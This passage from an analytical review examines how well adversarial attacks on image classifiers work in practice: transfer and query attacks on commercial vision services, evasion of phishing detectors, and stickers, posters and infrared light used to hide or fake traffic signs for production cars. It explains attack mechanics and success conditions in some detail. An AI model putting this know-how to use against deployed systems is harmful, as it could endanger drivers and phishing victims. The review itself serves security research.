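Another experiment in the study raises more doubt about how much the surrogate's gradient matters. Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random and used the surrogate only to check whether the resulting picture fooled it. They tried up to 1,000 random patterns per picture, stopping at the first that worked. These patterns caused errors on 39.1% of pictures on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon, an average of 29%.

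That is more than FGSM achieved with the ResNet surrogates, even though FGSM also moves every value by the full 0.1. The comparison may not be exact, because the surrogates may have differed. But at this budget, noise alone may cause many of the errors, and the study did not test random patterns selected without the surrogate. At smaller budgets, random noise would probably do much less harm, as it did to most of the networks in PRBench.

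### Which laboratory findings held up

Earlier experiments on transfer used networks that the researchers had trained or downloaded themselves. They found that simple attacks transfer better than sophisticated ones, and this was also true on the commercial services, where one-step FGSM, for example, beat PGD. Mao and colleagues suggest that an attack that uses too much detail about the surrogate produces changes that work only on the surrogate.

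The size of the changes may explain part of this. The C&W attack looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so its pictures end up barely across the surrogate's boundary, and another network's boundary may be slightly farther away. The researchers ran the attack without its optional safety margin, which would have pushed the pictures farther across. FGSM, by contrast, changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed.

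Across all the attacks, the misclassification rate correlated strongly with the L2 length of the change (above 0.8) and much less with its L-infinity size, the largest change to any pixel value (at most 0.41). Raising the L-infinity limit, which earlier work had stressed, helps attacks mainly because it allows a change with a greater L2 length.

Other findings held up only in part or not at all:

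- Earlier researchers had reported that targeted attacks almost never transfer. On the services they did, though only 3% to 10% of the time.
- VGG surrogates lost the advantage that Su and colleagues had found. On the services, no family of surrogates was clearly best.
- Simpler surrogates were supposed to work better. VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper versions by almost eight percentage points, and for naming objects, the depth of a ResNet surrogate made no difference.
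- A larger lead for the wrong class in the surrogate's raw scores was supposed to help. A larger lead in its probabilities was a better predictor.

Mao and colleagues also question the common idea that an attack transfers when the surrogate is similar to the target. Surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet were about 5% more accurate, which should have made them more like a good commercial network. On the object task, pretraining raised the matching rate by two percentage points but lowered the misclassification rate by about the same amount. If similarity were a single quantity, both rates should have moved in the same direction.

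The choice of surrogate mattered little overall. Differences between services explained 65% of the variation in the misclassification rate for objects, and the choice of attack explained another 24%. The surrogate's starting weights and training data together added about one percentage point.

In the study, images that the surrogate model misclassified before any change made better starting points for an attack. Choosing such images is a less certain tip, because they may simply be hard images that the services also misclassified.

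### Attacks that learn from the answers

Query attacks need many uploads, and how they work depends on what the service returns.

If the service returns scores, the attacker can measure a gradient without seeing the network. To find how the score $p$ changes with pixel value $i$, the attacker raises that value by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount and compares the two answers:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{p(x + h e_i) - p(x - h e_i)}{2h} ,$$

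where $e_i$ is a picture that is 1 at value $i$ and 0 everywhere else. This takes two queries per pixel value. According to Reza and colleagues, an early attack called ZOO worked this way. For an ImageNet picture, one complete gradient would take 301,056 queries. Later attacks save queries by changing many values at once in random patterns and estimating the gradient from the combined effects.

If the service returns only a label, small changes to an image usually don't change the output. Attacks such as HopSkipJump therefore start from a picture that already gets a wrong label. The attacker blends it with the original and uses a binary search to find the point where the label changes. Each query halves the range left to search, so 20 queries locate that point to within a millionth of the starting distance.

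At the boundary, even a tiny change can flip the label, so labels become informative again. The attacker adds $N$ faint random patterns $u_1, \dots, u_N$, one at a time, and records $s_i = +1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is right. The average

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i u_i$$

points roughly toward the side with the wrong label. The attacker takes a step in that direction, searches again for the boundary on the way back to the original, and repeats the process. The picture keeps its wrong label while it comes to look more and more like the original.

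Most random patterns waste queries because they hardly affect the network's answer. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, show that useful patterns make up only a small part of the space of possible changes. A gradient step combines the patterns that raise or lower each class's score, so with 1,000 classes it uses at most 1,000 patterns, even though the image has 150,528 values.

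An outsider doesn't know the target network's gradients, but gradients are similar from one network to another. Liu and colleagues computed gradients on a public network and trained an autoencoder to compress them into a much smaller space. They drew the random patterns for a query attack from that space. The public network doesn't have to do the same task as the target. For example, they used pictures of faces to prepare an attack on a bird classifier.

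They tested the method with HopSkipJump on ImageNet pictures that the target networks had classified correctly. The attack saw only labels, and a success had to stay within an L2 length of 2:

| Network | Success rate, ordinary patterns | Success rate, learned patterns | Median length of change, ordinary | Median length, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 61% | 79–80% | 1.63 | 1.07–1.12 |
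| EfficientNet | 49% | 69–74% | 2.05 | 1.30–1.49 |

The ranges cover four ways of choosing which parts of the gradients to emphasize. A perturbation with an L2 length of 2 is small. By comparison, changing every value of an ImageNet picture by 0.1, as in the strongest transfer attacks on the services, gives a length of about 39.

Receiving scores as well as labels doesn't guarantee a better attack. In two tests of Bandits, an older score-based attack, accuracy within the same limit stayed at 94% and 98%, and the learned patterns lowered it only to about 68% and 84%. An attacker who receives scores can ignore them and use a label-only method, so these figures show a weakness in Bandits, not that publishing scores is safe.

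Query attacks are harder and need more queries when the limit on the size of image changes is tighter. Reza and colleagues note that even the Square Attack, one of the best methods that use scores, has a low success rate and uses queries inefficiently when only small changes are allowed. Their own attack also did better with more queries and a looser limit. It needs a probability for every class, but the services that Mao and colleagues tested return scores for only some labels. Liu and colleagues consider attacks that use only the predicted label the most realistic, since many applications show users nothing else.

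Commercial services charge for queries, and Liu and colleagues note that sending many in a short time can trigger the provider's intrusion alerts.

In *How Stealthy is Stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and Zanero judge black-box attacks by whether the altered picture survives compression, escapes automatic detection and looks normal to a person. They found that existing methods tend to do well on one criterion at the expense of the others. A success rate that ignores all three therefore probably overstates how often an attack would work through an ordinary upload.

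### How criminals get past a phishing detector

Criminals already have a reason to fool some image classifiers. They steal passwords with phishing pages that imitate the websites of banks and other well-known companies, and some security companies use neural networks to detect pages that look like a known brand's.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied how attackers get past such systems in practice. The team included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

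The researchers then obtained data from a phishing detector that a security company had in everyday use. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing samples, and experts had to review them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. They found no sign that anyone had used gradients.

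This shows that an attacker can get past a commercial neural network without knowing anything about adversarial examples. It doesn't give a success rate for attacks on the detector, because the researchers don't say how many phishing pages it examined that month.

A phishing attacker must also deceive the people who see the page, not just the network. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people webpages that a company's phishing detector had been unable to classify confidently, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including computing experts, while most participants easily recognized other pages as phishing. Most of the hundreds of pages that the company supplied were poorly made.

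### Why an attacker might not bother with gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the lack of gradient attacks mainly to cost. Criminals choose the cheapest method that works, and the classifier is usually only one part of a larger system.

One example is Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers. The early layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including query attacks, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system doesn't respond immediately, and its decision may depend on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made a difference. HopSkipJump would get little usable information from such a system, because it needs a clear answer to every query.

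Apruzzese and colleagues' other example is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could not see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers therefore argue that an attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of human work, and that time often matters more than the number of queries.

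Academic research has paid little attention to how much money and human effort attacks require. One review of 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 found 88 on attacks against machine learning and defenses against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

The economic argument can change as tools improve. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who says the expense lies in building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognizable trace, not in computing an adversarial example. AI agents can now do some of that programming, as the tests on published defenses showed.

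### What the missing evidence can and cannot show

Using gradients leaves no obvious mark on an image, so someone who examines a page that fooled a detector can recognize an old trick but may be unable to tell whether an optimization program produced an unusual pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues call this task a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is impossible to provide, and write that real attackers may compute gradients "but we cannot prove it (yet)." They want more research on how to identify adversarial examples after an attack.

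Their sample may also have missed the most successful attacks. The commercial detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe uses a network to score how closely a page resembles each known brand. It marks high-scoring pages as phishing and low-scoring pages as harmless, and sends only the pages in between to human reviewers. A phishing page whose perturbation worked perfectly would get a low score and never reach the reviewers. If the 9,000 samples came from a queue like this, they would contain attacks that partly worked but few that worked completely.

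Attackers can search for weaknesses without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of software that identifies malicious files, points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones. Query attacks on image services work in a similar way. A finding that nobody computes gradients therefore doesn't rule out automated searches.

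*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of people who build machine learning systems, found some cases of evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to get past a model, and of poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model's training data. Respondents were more concerned about ordinary security problems such as access control. The survey covers machine learning in general, so it doesn't give a rate for image classifiers.

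*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics attacked a product to show that it was possible, and it was unclear who would want to do the same for gain. These cases are good evidence that the products were vulnerable, but they are weak evidence that criminals exploit such weaknesses.

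*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim about gradients for systems that detect intruders in computer networks, and argues that most defenses against such attacks have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits there. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors for the claim, so it isn't independent evidence. Its other reasons are that attackers can't see a deployed model's gradients and that outsiders aren't supposed to query these systems. Those reasons apply less well to image recognition, where paying customers may send queries and attackers can sometimes recover a network from a phone app.

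A detector that has faced only crude attacks may also be easy to fool with better ones. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) designed new attacks on PhishIntention and Dynaphish, two phishing detectors from academic research, and found them significantly less robust than their designers had reported. The designers' tests, like those of many defenses that Croce and Hein examined, used attacks too weak to reveal how vulnerable the detectors were.

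## Printed stickers tested on traffic sign recognition in cars

A car takes its own pictures of traffic signs, so an attacker has to alter the sign itself, usually with a printed sticker, as in the stop-sign example from the QuadAttacK press release. Someone attacking an online service can instead upload an altered image file.

Ningfei Wang and co-authors tested three published attacks on four production cars and presented the results at the security conference NDSS in 2025. Of the 30 combinations they tried, 28 never worked and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% on academic models.

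### From video frames to the dashboard

Many new cars read traffic signs and show them to the driver. A neural network called an object detector looks for signs in each frame of a video and names the ones it finds. Other software then combines the results from many frames.

*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system whose tracker links detections of the same sign across frames and can recover a sign after a shadow or another vehicle briefly obscures it. The system missed 0.49% of signs in more than 2,500 hours of ordinary driving. The rate was 0.66% on rural roads and 1.16% on highways, where a fast car captures fewer frames of each sign.

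Earlier studies of attacks on sign recognition mostly tested the detector alone and reported the average share of frames, taken from a range of distances, on which the attack worked. Wang and co-authors instead judged success by what the driver would see. An attack hid a speed limit sign if the sign was not on the display when the car passed it, and hid a stop sign if the sign stayed off the display until the car passed it.

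### Thirty combinations on four cars

The three attacks are known as RP2, SIB and FTE. Wang and co-authors considered them the most likely to work on commercial systems, and used them to make altered signs meant to evade a detector. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the attacks' original developers.

The researchers couldn't inspect the cars' networks, so they used transfer attacks, as Mao and colleagues had done with online services. Their surrogate models were YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, two widely used object detectors. They ran three attacks on each surrogate, which gave six altered versions of each kind of sign.

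The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands in the US. One recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both. With six altered signs for each of the five pairs of car and sign type, there were 30 combinations.

The researchers tested each combination three times on the roof of a parking structure, driving toward the sign at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. All of the cars recognized the unaltered signs every time. These are the numbers of successful attacks:

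| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Surrogate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| | | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB | 46.1% | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| | | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
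| FTE | 89.8% | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| | | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The original success rates poorly predicted the results on the cars. FTE had the highest rate and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed in every run here. RP2 had the lowest rate, yet one version of it kept car 2 from detecting the stop sign in every run.

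### What two successes in 30 can show

The 30 combinations were not an independent random sample, because the researchers chose the cars and the attacks, each pair of car and sign type appears six times, and both successes involve the same pair. If they were such a sample, two successes would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 22% for the true rate.

The figure also depends on what is counted. The attacks worked in 7% of the combinations, but at least one worked on one of the four cars (25%) and on one of the two systems that read stop signs (50%). An attacker who first tried all six altered stop signs on a car of the same model as car 2 would have found two that hid the sign.

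Three runs are weak evidence about a single combination, because an attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The failures are more informative together. If each of the 28 unsuccessful combinations worked 10% of the time, and the runs were independent, the chance of all 84 runs failing would be about one in 7,000.

Wang and co-authors estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They added up the sales of five brands to get this figure. They tested only four cars, but named five possible models to keep the companies anonymous. The estimate also assumes that one model can represent every car its brand sold, so it measures the brands' market share more than how far the results generalize.

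The success rate may be low partly because the study used reproductions of the attacks, which gave somewhat different results on academic models than the original papers reported. Better attacks might also succeed where these failed, as they did on many of the defended networks that Croce and Hein retested.

The slow driving may have made hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to work for as long as the sign is in range. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters to a sign at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph.

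The researchers reported the successful attacks to the manufacturer of car 2. Their agreement with the companies prevents them from naming the car, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same car model or find out whether the manufacturer has fixed the weakness.

### How a car's memory changes the odds

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and co-authors found that three of the four cars use what the researchers call spatial memorization. Once such a car detects a sign, it keeps the result until it has driven past where the sign stood.

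To test whether the cars retain a sign after it disappears, the researchers parked each car, held up a sign for one to three seconds and then hid it. After waiting 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the sign in every run, even when they had only one second to detect it and the wait was 60 seconds. Car 1 never retained it. Ordinary object tracking typically retains an object for at most three seconds.

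On a car with this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign. A fake sign has to succeed only once. Suppose there are $n$ such moments, the outcomes are independent, and an attack has a probability $p$ of working at each one. Then

$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

If an attack must work at all 20 moments to hide a sign, one that works 90% of the time at each moment hides it on only 12% of approaches, because $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. A fake sign has to work at only one of the 20 moments to appear, so one that works just 10% of the time at each moment appears on 88% of approaches. To succeed on half of all approaches, an attack that hides a sign would have to work about 96.6% of the time at each moment, while a fake sign would need only 3.4%.

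In practice, the moments are not independent, since two frames taken a fraction of a second apart look nearly identical. If the outcome were the same at every moment of an approach, the 90% attack would hide the sign on 90% of approaches. The true figure should be between 12% and 90%.

Wang and co-authors designed new success metrics that account for this memory. In their example, the approach is divided into two stretches of road, and an attack never works on one and always works on the other. The usual metric averages the two to get 50%, whether the attack hides a sign or creates a fake one. With spatial memorization, the success rate for the whole approach is 0% for hiding a sign and 100% for creating a fake one.

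However, spatial memorization can't fully explain the failed attacks, because all six altered stop signs failed on car 1, which doesn't have it. The perturbations may not have transferred from the surrogates to that car's own network. Car 2 does have spatial memorization, and it was the only car that any attack fooled. The two attacks that fooled it probably worked on nearly every frame. If each approach had 20 independent moments, an attack would need about a 99% chance of working at each one to have an even chance of succeeding in all three runs.

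### Fake signs on two production cars

The press release from UC Irvine (2025), where Wang did the research as a doctoral student, claimed more than the results showed. It said stickers on stop or speed limit signs could confuse self-driving vehicles, but none of the 18 combinations with speed limit signs had worked. It also said attacks could make nonexistent signs appear to some vehicles, but the tests of the three attacks on cars covered only hiding signs. Those tests recorded what the cars displayed, not how they drove. Wang said in the release that spatial memorization made it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign.

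Later that year, a team that included Wang and another researcher from the first study did test fake signs on cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, which uses an image generator to design a poster that a detector misidentifies as a traffic sign. The poster might show a ghost or a panda, and an attacker could put it on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a T-shirt.

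DiffSign starts from random noise or an existing picture and repeatedly adjusts the generator's output. One part of its loss function favors pictures that the detector labels as the chosen sign, and another keeps the picture close to a written description that leaves out telltale features such as the word "STOP." At each step, DiffSign places the picture in a street scene and varies its appearance so that the final version will fool the detector from different viewpoints.

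Ma and colleagues printed the designs as posters 60 centimeters square and drove two production cars past them on a sunny afternoon. They wanted one car to display a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. They made ten passes in each arrangement, with the poster in front of the car or off to the side, and cleared the car's memory between passes. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of all passes.

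Spatial memorization would produce a gap like the one between 97% for fake signs and 6.67% for hidden ones. But the two studies used different attacks and may have tested different cars, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to memorization. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two kinds of sign are a very small sample.

Their outdoor tests on ordinary detectors show how misleading an average over frames can be. A fake stop sign designed with YOLO v5 fooled YOLO v4, an older detector, in these shares of frames:

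| Distance | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a false stop sign | 100% | 100% | 93% | 44% | 32% | 17% | 64% |

A car that used this detector and stored the signs it detected would almost certainly register the fake sign, since the poster works on every frame within ten meters. If a hiding attack had the same six success rates, and the car had one independent chance to detect the real sign in each range, the sign would stay hidden on only about 2% of approaches.

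One brief detection of a fake sign may not be enough to change how a car drives. In a driving simulator, a fake sign made with DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs, while one made with SIB never did. Ma and colleagues explain that the detector recognized the SIB sign only at short range, which left the car too little time to react. In their outdoor comparison, SIB worked up to about 15 meters away and DiffSign up to 30.

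Part of DiffSign's success might come from posters that look a lot like traffic signs. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether the pictures contained a real sign of the target type. For DiffSign, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for genuine signs. In simulation, removing the part of the loss function aimed at the detector cut the success rate to 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed limit signs, so most of the success there came from optimizing the posters against the detector. They did not repeat this comparison on the cars.

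### Hand-picked signs in 2019

Six years before the NDSS study, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman tried to make a real car misread one speed limit as another using printed signs. They reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) that about 40% of the signs fooled the car.

The researchers created the perturbations on their own classifier and restricted them to shades of gray, so that they could pass for wear or sun damage. They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work on a car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. They therefore showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from different angles and distances, and ran the photographs through a second classifier. For each candidate, they calculated

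$$\frac{\text{views where the second classifier misread the altered sign but read the original correctly}}{\text{views where it read the original correctly}} .$$

This excludes views from which the classifier couldn't recognize even the original sign. About 100 candidates scored above 0.9, and the researchers picked by hand which of these to print. They then drove a car around a test track in Israel's Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, in changing daylight. The signs that fooled the classifier did so on almost every lap.

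The 40% success rate covers only signs that had already passed a demanding test. If the researchers had printed 40 signs, the 16 successes would have been about 1% of the original candidates, although some of the rejected signs might have worked too. A patient attacker can screen signs in the same way, so 40% is a reasonable guide to what such an attacker could achieve on that car. Someone who used published attacks without screening them could expect a rate closer to 6.67%.

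The studies also defined success differently. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car didn't react to the altered sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a sensible response. Wang and colleagues counted the same outcome as a success, because their attacks were meant to hide signs. The 2019 figure also includes cases where the recognition system froze for about a minute, which the researchers had not expected and couldn't explain without access to the software.

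### Newer attacks and a partial defense

Several recent attacks are designed to avoid conspicuous stickers. *The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses fluorescent ink, and *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025) uses patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back toward its source.

Other attacks use near-infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras can. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an infrared lamp shines through a printed film and casts a pattern of squares onto the sign. The equipment costs about $50. When the camera was in a vehicle moving at 10 or 30 km/h, the attack succeeded 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the speed and the attacker's goal. The researchers measured these rates with their own camera and classifiers,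 not a car's built-in system.

Daylight weakens this attack. In simulations with European signs, it made a speed limit sign look like the lowest limit 96% of the time in very dim light (10 lux), 41% at 4,000 lux and 5% at 5,000 lux. Wang and co-authors tested their printed signs at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. The attack also requires a camera without an infrared filter.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mount a spinning strip of infrared lights in front of the sign. The strip turns so fast that a camera records it as a complete pattern, and an attacker can switch the lights on remotely for a chosen vehicle. The camera's exposure must last at least one full rotation, which takes a fiftieth of a second at 50 rotations per second, so the attack mainly suits dawn and night. Kühr and colleagues report high success rates on 12 classifiers at up to 20 meters.

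Defenses against stickers have had some success on single photographs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which two RP2 stickers covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary classifiers were tested on photographs from four distances and classified the sign correctly in six of 16 cases. When trained with a new method, they were correct in 12 of 16.

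The same attack had failed on speed limit signs in all six of its combinations with commercial cars. But the photographs were taken from less than five meters away, and the two studies used different surrogates, so we can't attribute the difference to the cars' use of video alone. The stickers in the photographs were also designed on networks other than the defended one, and the new training method has yet to be tested against an attacker who can compute gradients on the defended network. Many earlier defenses failed that kind of test.
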